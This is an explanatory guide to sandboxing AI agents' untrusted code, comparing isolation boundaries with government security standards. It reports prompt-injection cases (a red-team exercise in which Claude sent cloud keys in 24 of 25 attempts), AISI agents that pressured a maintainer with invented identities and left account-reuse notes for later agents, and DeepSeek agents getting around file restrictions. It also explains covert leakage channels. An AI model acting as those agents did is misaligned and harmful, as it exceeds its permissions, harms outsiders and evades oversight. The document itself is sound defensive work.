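# Sandboxing untrusted code for AI agents, compared with cloud, defence-contractor and classified-system standards

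## Sandboxes and the four sets of rules compared

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, use up or contact. Engineers build sandboxes to run untrusted code, meaning code that nobody accountable has reviewed. Web browsers, for example, have long confined the scripts on web pages. AI agents have made this need far more common. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result, and many of its actions consist of writing a program and running it. Usually nobody has first read that program or most of the packages it uses, which are ready-made bundles of code from public collections.

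Asking the user to approve each step helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes the sandboxes around its Claude models, reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

### One task from script to result

Suppose someone keeps a spreadsheet of sales figures on a laptop and asks an agent to chart them. The model replies with a short script in the programming language Python. The script can't do anything until the agent program, the ordinary software that relays messages between the model and the computer, saves and runs it. The script then has the permissions of the account that launched it, which on a laptop is usually the user's own. It can open the spreadsheet, but also the user's photographs, old tax returns and any file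 of access keys.

The script needs a charting package that the laptop lacks, so it runs an installer, which downloads the package and any others it depends on from a public registry. Many package systems let a package run commands during installation, so a stranger's code may run with the user's permissions before the script draws the chart. Programmers already take this risk. Anthropic notes that the typical user of its coding agent runs npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, on untrusted sources several times a week.

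Next the script loads the package, and the two run as one program. The computer doesn't track who wrote which line, so the package can do anything the script can. It can read a key and, if the laptop has an internet connection, send it to a stranger.

The result then becomes part of the text the model works from and can influence what it does next, as Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for securing agents in data centres. This gives unreviewed code a way to influence the model through its output. A malicious package could print an instruction to the model just below the sales totals, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The package does not need to open another file itself if it can get the model to write a second script that does.

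Untrusted code can also run before the model has written anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project contained a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code read the file while starting up, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, and ran the attacker's command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

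### The computing terms

An operating system runs the charting script as a process, which is a running program with its own portion of memory. The installer runs as another process. Neither can use the disk or the network directly, so both have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network access. When the script opens the spreadsheet, the kernel checks that the account may read the file and then fetches its contents. A request to the kernel is called a system call. On Linux, a program opens a file with the system call "openat" and a network connection with "connect".

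A sandbox can limit what a process obtains through the kernel. Claude Code does this with tools for macOS and Linux that let the agent's commands write inside the project folder and block their network access by default. A container goes further by giving a group of processes its own view of files and network. A script that lists the disk might therefore return different folders in two containers. Both containers still send their system calls to the same kernel, so Podala Narasimha treats a single flaw in that kernel as enough for an escape.

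A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that creates VMs and divides the real processor and memory among them. Apple supplies one with macOS, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses it to run a Linux VM on the user's Mac. The Mac is the host, which provides the sandbox, and the Linux system is the guest, which runs inside it. A script in the guest can list the guest's processes but not the Mac's. The only Mac files it can access are those in the folder the user picked and in a folder of Claude settings. Passwords stay in the Mac's own store and never enter the guest.

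Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, such as a script's upload of the spreadsheet to an outside website or the installer's request to the registry. Engineers commonly limit egress with an allowlist, which blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. Podala Narasimha gives a sample allowlist that lets an agent reach only the service that looks up network names, a gateway that checks the agent's requests to use tools, and a single address for the model. The charting script could not fetch its package under that list. Somebody would have to add the registry, with whatever risk that brings, or install the package beforehand.

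### Who writes the rules, whom they bind and who checks

Someone building such a sandbox can look to four sources for a standard, though not all of them are strictly rules.

Each AI developer sets its own sandboxing rules for its products, and those rules bind no one else. The company's own staff check the sandboxing, as do outside researchers who report flaws and customers' security teams before they buy. Anthropic has also published the source code of Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone can inspect it.

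The US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence contractors. The regulation, published online as eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), applies to contractors and subcontractors whose own unclassified systems handle federal contract information or controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that rules require its holders to protect. Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds another 24. Compliance is checked by the contractor itself, by accredited private assessors or, at Level 3, by a government assessment centre.

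For now, contractors assess themselves. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have expanded outside assessment from 10 November. A memo of 3 September made the suspension binding on contracting officers, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird explains that officials may not require private assessments at Level 2 during the suspension, which also covers the government's Level 3 assessments. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Self-assessments and the duties behind them still apply.

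Cloud providers rent virtual machines to customers who share hardware. The provider designs the separation between those customers and is contractually bound to deliver it. For US government agencies, official requirements come through FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, normally after an outside assessor has examined them. The Defense Department adds its own grades, called impact levels, based on how sensitive the data is. Commercial customers mostly have to rely on the provider's audit reports.

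The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), made up of US departments and agencies, sets the rules for classified systems. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) is mandatory for everyone who runs a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons as well as those for classified information. An authorising official, the senior person who accepts the risk of running a system, must approve its security rating and security plan.

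### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control is a single security requirement in a catalogue. The main US catalogue is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts controls into twenty families, from access control to supply-chain risk. One control, CM-7(5), requires an allowlist of programs so that only authorised software can run.

Organisations apply only part of the catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines three baselines, or default sets of controls, for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage. Federal agencies must start from one of these or select their own set of controls, while private organisations can choose whether to use the baselines. An agency then tailors its baseline by adding or dropping controls to suit the system, and records a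 risk-based reason for each one it drops. CNSS adds that a shortage of money or staff does not count as a risk-based reason.

NIST's baselines need more tailoring for sandboxes than for most systems. One of their stated assumptions is that the information in a system stays useful for days or weeks. The sandbox in which Anthropic's chat service runs code keeps its files only for the length of a session, so some default controls will fit it badly. The baselines also leave out cases that a builder may care about, such as a skilled attacker already inside the organisation.

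An overlay is a set of adjustments to the catalogue, published for many organisations to use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers pick controls from the catalogue, alter them for the technology in question, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST is preparing a series for AI, with one overlay planned for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both are still proposals, listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Until these overlays are published, anyone who applies the catalogue to an agent's sandbox has to tailor the controls themselves.

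The three government-related sets all draw on this one catalogue, by different routes:

- For contractors, NIST derived a shorter list, Special Publication 800-171, from the moderate baseline and an older federal standard. It wrote the list for outside organisations that hold CUI, and NIST expects agencies to impose it through contracts. CMMC Level 2 copies Revision 2 of that list exactly. Revision 3 has since come out, with a spreadsheet that presents the requirements as an overlay on the catalogue, as COGR, an association of research universities, describes.
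- For cloud services, FedRAMP takes the baselines and adds set values and extra controls, according to Petronella's *NIST SP 800-53B*, a compliance firm's guide.
- For national security systems, CNSS adopts the catalogue and the baselines and puts further controls on top, on the assumption that hostile insiders exist and that skilled attackers may already have got in. Even these baselines do not cover classified data, for which CNSS has a separate overlay.

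The sets share a common source, but they differ in how demanding they are and which harms they address. The contractors' list concentrates on confidentiality. A charting script that wiped a shared folder or used up all the memory on a server, without leaking anything, would do damage outside the list's main purpose. CNSS rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and assigns controls to each, whereas NIST gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings.

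### A boundary, a rule and evidence

People use the word "secure" for technical boundaries, rules and evidence. A virtual machine around the charting script is a technical boundary, a regulation's requirement to have a boundary is a rule, and the record of a competent tester who tried to get out and failed is evidence. A comparison of strictness goes wrong if it sets one organisation's boundary against another's rule.

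Rules often leave the mechanism open. One Level 3 requirement in eCFR is to "Employ physical isolation techniques or logical isolation techniques or both". A contractor could offer a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer in a locked room, and these differ greatly in how hard they are to break out of. Anthropic put an office assistant inside a virtual machine, though nothing in CMMC or the CNSS instruction required it, because it judged that office workers could not be expected to vet technical commands.

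The CMMC regulation defines an assessment as a check of how far an organisation has implemented its controls correctly, whether they work as intended and whether they produce the desired result. A careful design may lack this kind of evidence. Podala Narasimha describes seven layers of defence but states that the paper does not measure how often attacks succeed against them. A stronger boundary can also make evidence harder to collect. When companies tried Claude Cowork, their security teams found that the software they use to watch staff laptops for signs of attack could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

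CMMC Level 2 still has the 110 requirements it had before July 2026, but since the suspension a contractor's own statement has been enough to show that it meets them. Contractors can still face legal consequences for false statements. On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government alleged the companies claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they fell short of the security requirements in their contracts. They had allegedly gone for long periods without written security plans, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored defence documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the equivalent of FedRAMP's moderate baseline. The government did not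 allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

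## Deciding what the sandbox must guarantee

Before choosing a boundary, a builder needs to write a threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, what is worth protecting and which parts of the system to trust. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends making one when planning to deploy an agent. The builder then turns the threat model into guarantees, which are statements that a test could prove false.

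### The running example

Suppose a company offers a coding agent as a service. Customers provide private code, and the agent changes it, installs the public packages it needs and runs the code's tests. The company runs the agent 10,000 times a day. Each run lasts 10 minutes and uses 2 virtual processors (shares of a physical processor) and 4 GiB of memory.

That makes 100,000 minutes of running time a day, or an average of about 69 runs at once, using 139 virtual processors and 278 GiB of memory. If all the work fell within eight office hours, the average would be about 208 runs at once. A large server can hold dozens of such runs, so different customers' code will share hardware unless the company pays for separate machines.

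### Four sources of harm

Faulty code can do damage without any attacker. The model might write a clean-up command that deletes the wrong folder, or a test that never finishes and fills the disk with its output. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes such accidents alongside deliberate attacks.

An attacker might give a malicious package almost the same name as a popular one and wait for an agent to install it by mistake. In the coding service, the attacker would probably want the customer's code or any access keys within reach.

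Planted instructions, or prompt injection, can appear in a project's documentation, a package's output or even the user's own request. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included an instruction to send cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no obvious sign of an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

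A model can also overstep its task when nobody has planted anything. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case at the institute from July 2026. AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times, with internet access open and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI warns against generalising from such unusual conditions, and some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

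A sandbox can't distinguish between these causes and doesn't need to. In *SideKernel*, a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis (2026) treats the agent as an adversary with full control of the sandbox's interior, whatever made it hostile. The causes still matter when choosing tests, because a limit that stops an accident may not stop an attacker. For example, *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) caps memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but concede that Linux's built-in limits are stronger against a program that deliberately looks for memory the count misses.

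### Eight guarantees and their tests

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for producing software securely, is a good model for the wording. At its strictest build level, it lists things that must not be possible. One build must not be able to read the build platform's secrets, for example, or alter the memory of another build on the same machine. A tester can attempt each of these, whereas nobody can attempt "builds are securely isolated". The coding service could write its guarantees in the same way:

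1. No run can alter the host. The tester takes administrator rights inside the guest, tries to change the host's files and settings, and compares them with a copy made beforehand. A stricter version would also limit what a run can learn about the host. In a separate test, AISI cut an agent off from outside networks except for access to language models. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the operator's full name and part of the cloud set-up.

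2. No run can read another customer's data. The tester puts a unique phrase in one customer's code and searches for it from another customer's run.

3. A run can contact only the package registry, and only to download. This assumes that the agent program, which has to contact the model, stays outside the sandbox. Naming the destination is not enough. Claude Cowork used to allow all traffic to Anthropic's own address, and a planted file could get Claude to upload the user's files there, into an attacker's account. Public registries accept uploads too, so the tester should try to publish the customer's code as a package as well as trying forbidden addresses.

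4. No run contains a credential that works after the run ends. A credential is a password, key or token that grants access. If the company fetches the customer's code itself and copies it in, the run needs no key to the customer's account. The tester searches the guest's files, memory and settings, and later tries whatever turned up.

5. No run can exceed 2 virtual processors, 4 GiB of memory, a fixed amount of disk or 10 minutes. The tester runs programs that try to exceed each limit and checks that neighbouring runs keep their speed. The company has to choose the disk limit. Podala Narasimha sets it at 512 MiB (half a GiB) in a sample sandbox, which a large project's packages could exceed.

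6. Nothing from one run reaches a later one. The tester leaves a marker in every place that accepts one and looks for it in the next run. A shared store of downloaded packages would spare the company many repeat downloads, but one run could plant a false package there for the others. SLSA therefore requires a build to give identical output with and without such a store. Leftovers can also sit outside the sandbox. In AISI's incident, one agent left instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

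7. No returned file can run on the company's systems or point outside its own folder. Each run returns changed code and a test report. The tester returns a program disguised as a report and a link to the host's password file. Passing this test does not make the contents true, since a malicious package could fake a report that every test passed.

8. Every command, network connection and returned file appears in a record that the run cannot change. The tester tries to erase the traces from inside and compares the record with what actually happened. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs. It illustrates the danger with an agent that installs security updates and deletes the firewall's logs because an insider has added that request to a routine prompt.

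Each of these sentences expands into many smaller checks. SandboxEval, a test suite listed in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), covers 51 properties.

The guarantees also depend on what the builder trusts. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, and they leave out attacks that use kernel flaws or side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. That choice is easier to justify on a developer's own computer, where Sandlock runs, than on a server running strangers' code. An attacker could become a customer of the coding service, so the company has to consider both kinds of attack.

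### The confinement problem

The problem of side channels long predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data, and the confinement problem is how to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. In the coding service, the data is the customer's code and the program's owner is the author of a package.

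Lampson described three kinds of channel through which the data could escape:

- A storage channel is anything that the confined program can change and an outside program can read. A temporary file is the obvious case, but a file lock also works. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the confined program can hold the file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. It can send a message this way without permission to write anything.
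- A legitimate channel is one that the program needs for its work, with extra information hidden in it. Lampson's example was the bill for using the program. In the coding service it could be the downloads. A malicious package might request one of two other packages by the same author, who would read a 1 or a 0 from the download counts.
- A covert channel was never meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy computing and idleness while another program on the same machine notices the slowdowns. The package's author could buy an account with the coding service, listen from a run on the same server and receive the message with that run's results.

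A program that called no other program, not even the operating system, could not leak data. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative is to trust the operating system to block every channel, but someone must first find them all, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do so in a system of even moderate complexity. Noise from other programs doesn't prevent leaks either, because a suitable code can get a message through if the program has any effect at all on the machine.

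Lampson still thought that confinement was possible in principle. The operating system could force a program's visible use of the machine into a pattern fixed in advance, by slowing the program down or adding fake disk activity. In a 1975 reply, which a Purdue University lecture summarises, Steven Lipner concluded that operating systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels carried an unreasonable performance penalty. The penalty is hard to avoid because sharing hardware saves money by letting one run use capacity that another leaves idle, and any change in that idle capacity is a signal. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) shows that the problem remains by demonstrating a timing leak that persists across containers and virtual machines.

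A company that shares hardware between customers therefore has to accept some leakage and set a limit on it, which Lampson suggested as the less demanding option. The US Defense Department gave figures for such limits in its 1985 criteria for trusted computers. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of those criteria, classes a leakage rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable for most uses. It also recommends that, where possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

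In a 10-minute run, a package limited to 100 bits per second could send out 7,500 bytes, or roughly 200 lines of the customer's code. At 1 bit per second it could send 75 bytes, which is perhaps two lines of code but enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. Even at 1 bit every 10 seconds, it could leak one key over five runs. A limit of 1 bit per second may therefore be tolerable for source code, but only if the company also keeps long-lived credentials out of the sandbox. If the same malicious package got into all 10,000 daily runs, it could leak up to 750,000 bytes a day at 1 bit per second.

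NIST's current catalogue sets no maximum capacity for covert channels. Under its control SC-31, organisations identify possible covert channels and estimate their capacity. Under an optional addition, listed in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, they also reduce that capacity to a value they choose. CSF Tools' *SC-31* lists the control in none of the low, moderate or high baselines, so organisations that only adopt a baseline don't have to apply it.

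Any such limit covers only known channels. If a customer can't accept that, the company could give them a dedicated physical server. This follows the catalogue's principle of minimised sharing, which NIST explains as sharing a resource between components only when absolutely necessary. A dedicated server removes the channels that depend on sharing one, but the company pays for capacity that no other customer can use.

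### Two directions of protection

Lampson began the 1973 note by observing that designers of protection systems usually concentrate on guarding data and programs against unauthorised use. Most government security rules still mainly do this, protecting valuable information inside a system from untrusted people outside it. An agent's sandbox must instead protect everyone outside it from the untrusted code it contains.

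Prasakis distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with all other machines. The boundary with the host keeps the code from damaging the computer it runs on. The boundary with other machines has to stop the customer's data from leaving and the code from attacking outsiders. AISI's incident shows why a builder should test the two boundaries separately. The virtual machine protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but the internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed still exposed outsiders.

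Government rules differ in emphasis. The stated purpose of NIST's catalogue, which ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, includes protecting other organisations and the nation as well as the system's owner. SLSA's isolation rule is instead meant to protect a build from outside interference. It allows a build to contact outside services, so a platform could satisfy the rule even if a package sent the customer's code to a stranger.

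Some of the coding service's guarantees protect information, some prevent damage and some do both:

| Guarantee | Keeps information from outsiders | Keeps others safe from the code |
|---|---|---|
| No run can alter the host | Only indirectly, since an altered host could reveal what it holds | Yes |
| No run can read another customer's data | Yes | No, since code can do damage without reading anything |
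| Only downloads from the registry | Yes | Yes |
| No lasting credential inside | Yes, since a key is itself a secret | Yes, since a key lets code act on other systems |
| Fixed limits on processors, memory, disk and time | No | Yes |
| Nothing reaches a later run | Yes, for leftover data | Yes, for leftover programs |
| Returned files cannot run or point elsewhere | No | Yes |
| A record the run cannot change | Yes, by revealing leaks | Yes, by revealing attacks |

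A builder should therefore expect the least help from secrecy rules on resource limits and returned files.

The network guarantee serves both purposes, and the coding service could make it stricter by splitting each run in two. Wang and Zheng propose dividing an agent's task into stages with different permissions, so that a stage with access to private data has no network connection. The company could install the packages from the registry before the customer's code is in the sandbox, then cut the network and copy the code in. A malicious package could then no longer upload the code, signal through download counts, or attack outside systems during the tests. But an agent that finds a package missing halfway through the tests would have to start again in a fresh sandbox.

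## Choosing the isolation boundary

Sandboxed code can affect the host machine only through other code that handles its requests. Isolation boundaries differ in which code handles those requests and in what an attacker gains from a flaw in that code. Suppose a customer of the coding service runs a test program that opens the data file prices.csv by passing its path to the system call "openat", then calls "read" to get the contents. Every boundary must allow both calls while preventing the program from accessing the host's password file.

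### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process on the host, and the host's kernel restricts what it can do. On Linux, developers combine several tools for this. Landlock limits which files and network ports a process may use, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and bubblewrap gives the process a reduced view of the disk. The macOS equivalent is a policy system called Seatbelt.

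Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp. When the test program opens prices.csv, the kernel compares the path with the Landlock rules and either opens the file or returns an error. If the user wants to review file changes before keeping them, seccomp instead pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor process, which finds the right version of the file. Pausing calls creates a risk that another thread of the program could alter a request after the supervisor has approved it. For network connections, the supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself.

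This boundary holds only if the rules and the supervisor are sound and the host's kernel has no exploitable flaw in any system call the program can still make. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, when hostile customers share hardware. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves the comparison with Seatbelt open because it depends on the type of attacker.

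Process sandboxes add very little overhead. On a six-core workstation, Wang and Zheng timed a program that only prints a line of text. It took about 6 ms in Sandlock, 5 ms more than without it, and 44 times as long in Docker, a container system (medians of 20 runs). A database benchmark of 100,000 requests ran at normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of normal speed in Docker. Inspecting individual network messages adds more overhead, raising a round trip on the same machine from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this delay is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

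With 32 rules loaded, *ActPlane* (2026), another system that enforces rules in the kernel, added 1.9% to the time needed to replay recorded agent activity and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, which hides most of the slowdown. Kernel enforcement also breaks few workloads. Python, Node.js and the test tool pytest all ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders, although Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later.

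### Containers

In a container, the kernel looks up prices.csv in the container's own view of the disk. This view is usually a stack of read-only layers with a writable layer on top, and the kernel searches from the top down. The host's password file has no path in that view, so the test program can't name it. But the boundary depends on the entire shared kernel and the software that sets up the view.

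An agent can find a kernel flaw without trying to. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran an ordinary text search over every file it could see, including /proc/kpagecgroup, whose contents the kernel generates on request. Reading that file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent, looking for hidden answers, tried to get around a file restriction by using an obscure command to swap the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which add a second boundary between the containers and the physical server.

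How long a container takes to start depends mostly on what goes into it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started one with three large Python packages on a machine that had none of the container's files. It was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer containing the packages took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1. When they restored a snapshot, a saved copy of memory with one of the packages already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

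Coding agents show the same pattern over whole tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 software repair tasks in containers with two models. Setting up the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, even excluding downloads. The largest part of that setup was adjusting file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB. A builder who wants faster starts should therefore prepare packages and images before looking for a lighter boundary.

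### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. gVisor intercepts the request for prices.csv and hands it to the Sentry, which handles most system calls itself. If the file has to come from the host's disk, a helper process called the Gofer passes the request on to the host's operating system.

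The test program therefore never calls the host's kernel directly. An attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry or the Gofer, and then another in the smaller part of the host's kernel that these two can still use. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata Containers, which use virtual machines, because with gVisor the host still handles some of the calls.

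*ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways gVisor intercepts system calls. One, Systrap, works on machines without hardware support for virtualisation but needs extra communication between processes. The other uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and reduces the overhead of system calls.

Compatibility is the main practical problem with gVisor. The Sentry doesn't implement some Linux system calls, so some programs that work in Docker fail in gVisor (*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, 2025). The coding service would need to test gVisor on a wide range of customers' projects before adopting it.

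In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. These delays mattered little there because each model call took 500–3,000 ms. The slower file reads would affect the coding service more. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, tools such as compilers and test runners accounted for 13–24% of total task time. Even if all of that time were spent reading files, a 40% slowdown would lengthen a task by at most about a tenth. But installing packages involves opening thousands of small files, and the figures for sequential reads may not apply to that.

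### MicroVMs

*Firecracker: Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Alexandru Agache and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known microVM system. Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda, its serverless computing service, which runs customers' short programs on servers that Amazon manages.

In a Firecracker microVM, the request for prices.csv goes to the guest's own kernel. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns them without involving the host. Otherwise it requests a block of data from its virtual disk. Control then passes to the host, where Firecracker, running as an ordinary process, reads the block from the file that holds the disk's contents. The guest also has its own password file, which gives no access to the host.

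An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to find a flaw in the processor's virtualisation features, in KVM or in Firecracker. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which limits the amount of code open to attack. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, keeps the default seccomp filter on the Firecracker process but does not yet use the jailer, a companion program that confines the process further. Without the jailer, an attacker who broke into that process would face one fewer obstacle.

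Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container systems by running each container, or group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine. Podala Narasimha describes how an operator can choose gVisor or Kata with a single setting on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers.

**Getting files in and out.** SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for Macs, starts a small Linux guest with Apple's virtualisation software and shares the user's current folder with it. When the agent opens prices.csv, the guest requests the file by name, and code on the Mac opens the real file. That file-sharing code is therefore part of the isolation boundary. The agent can also change or delete anything in the folder, a risk Prasakis accepts for convenience.

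Ghosh instead copies the project onto a virtual disk, leaving out files that usually hold credentials, and returns the changes as a patch for the host to check. This suits the coding service better because it already copies in each customer's code.

Convenience matters more on a developer's own computer, where the user can turn the sandbox off. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were running them in a sandbox. Current and former sandbox users most often complained about networking, repeated set-up and file sharing.

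Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to Ghosh. An operating system can start a process quickly by copying an existing one, but a microVM needs its own virtual processors, devices and records in the host's kernel. *Aquifer* (2026) therefore treats restoring a snapshot as the main way to start microVMs faster. An operator can also keep a pool of them running in advance. A 300 ms start adds 0.05% to a 10-minute run, but it would matter far more on a laptop that started a new sandbox for every command.

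Once a virtual machine is running, it handles many requests at full speed. On an AMD server, Wu, Gu and colleagues timed one of the simplest system calls at 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style virtual machine and 404 nanoseconds in a container. The container's call took longer because it had to enter the host's kernel, where protections against side channels slowed it down. Requests that leave the virtual machine take longer. *Airlock* (2026), an agent sandbox that uses a channel between a virtual machine and its host, lengthened the average local tool call from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. Disk-heavy tasks were no slower, but calls in network-heavy tasks took 39% longer. Users would notice a smaller slowdown than these figures suggest, because model calls made up over 70% of the total time.

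**Memory.** DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server, and its servers average about 1.6 TB of memory. These are not hard limits, and the two kinds of sandbox ran different tasks, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much memory the boundary itself uses. Huang and colleagues identify two ways in which microVMs waste memory. The host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same disk data, and a guest that frees memory does not automatically return it to the host.

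They tested a remedy for each on real agent training tasks. Letting guests share one copy of disk data cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. Having guests report freed memory hardly changed peak memory use but cut total memory use over time by 21.2%. Sharing one copy between customers could also create a timing channel, since the speed of a read in one run might reveal whether another run had recently used the same data. The coding service could share only public base images and keep customers' files separate.

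*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) saves more memory by keeping the agent program's memory separate from that of the tools it starts, so the host can reclaim all of a tool's memory at once when the tool finishes. Wu, Liao and Gu replayed six recorded tasks with each of three coding agents in Firecracker. The memory held on the host over time fell by 34–45% compared with guests that already reported freed memory, and the agents took 1–5% longer.

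**Nested virtualisation.** Ordinary rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, so starting a microVM on one means running one virtual machine inside another. The processor directly supports only the outer hypervisor, so every switch between the inner guest and its own hypervisor passes through the outer one. Wu, Gu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which nesting made containers take 114% longer to start and cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3.

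DeepSeek avoided this problem by running the microVMs in its tests directly on physical servers. It uses rented cloud machines only for containers. gVisor's Systrap mode also avoids the problem. Wu, Gu and colleagues built ParaCell, which runs a separate guest kernel without the processor's virtualisation features. In tests run inside a virtual machine, it cut delays by up to 88% compared with Kata-style virtual machines. An attacker may be able to break ParaCell's separation between a program and its guest kernel, but would still face the boundary with the host, which accepts only 17 kinds of call.

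A virtual machine makes it harder to record what a run does, because file reads appear to the host as reads of disk blocks rather than of named files. Tracekit Box records each command the host starts in the guest, but not the processes those commands start. A recorder inside the guest could capture them, but code with administrator rights there could switch it off.

### Full virtual machines and graphics processors

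A full virtual machine can run systems that a microVM can't, such as Android. A file read follows the same path in both, but a full virtual machine's host software, such as QEMU, simulates many more devices, and a hostile guest can send malformed data to each one that is switched on. A full virtual machine is therefore not automatically a stronger boundary than a microVM, and Huang and colleagues give the two the same isolation rating. DeepSeek uses full virtual machines for tasks that need a complete operating system or a graphical display, although they use the most memory and processor time.

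Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate the choice because programs use them through a large driver. Containers that share a GPU normally also share the driver in the kernel, so a flaw in the driver is a flaw in the isolation between them. DeepSeek runs GPU programs in containers that it creates in advance. For speed tests, it uses an Nvidia feature that divides one GPU into isolated parts. It also reuses these containers after a clean-up that Huang and colleagues call "best-effort". Reusing them this way would break the coding service's guarantee that nothing from one run reaches a later one. If customers need GPUs, the service should give each customer a whole GPU or an isolated part of one, and start every run in a fresh environment.

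### Separate physical machines

If the code runs on a separate machine, that machine's kernel and disk handle the request for prices.csv, and no other computer is involved unless the file is on shared storage. Software runs at full speed, every device works, and even an attacker who fully controls the kernel gains only that machine.

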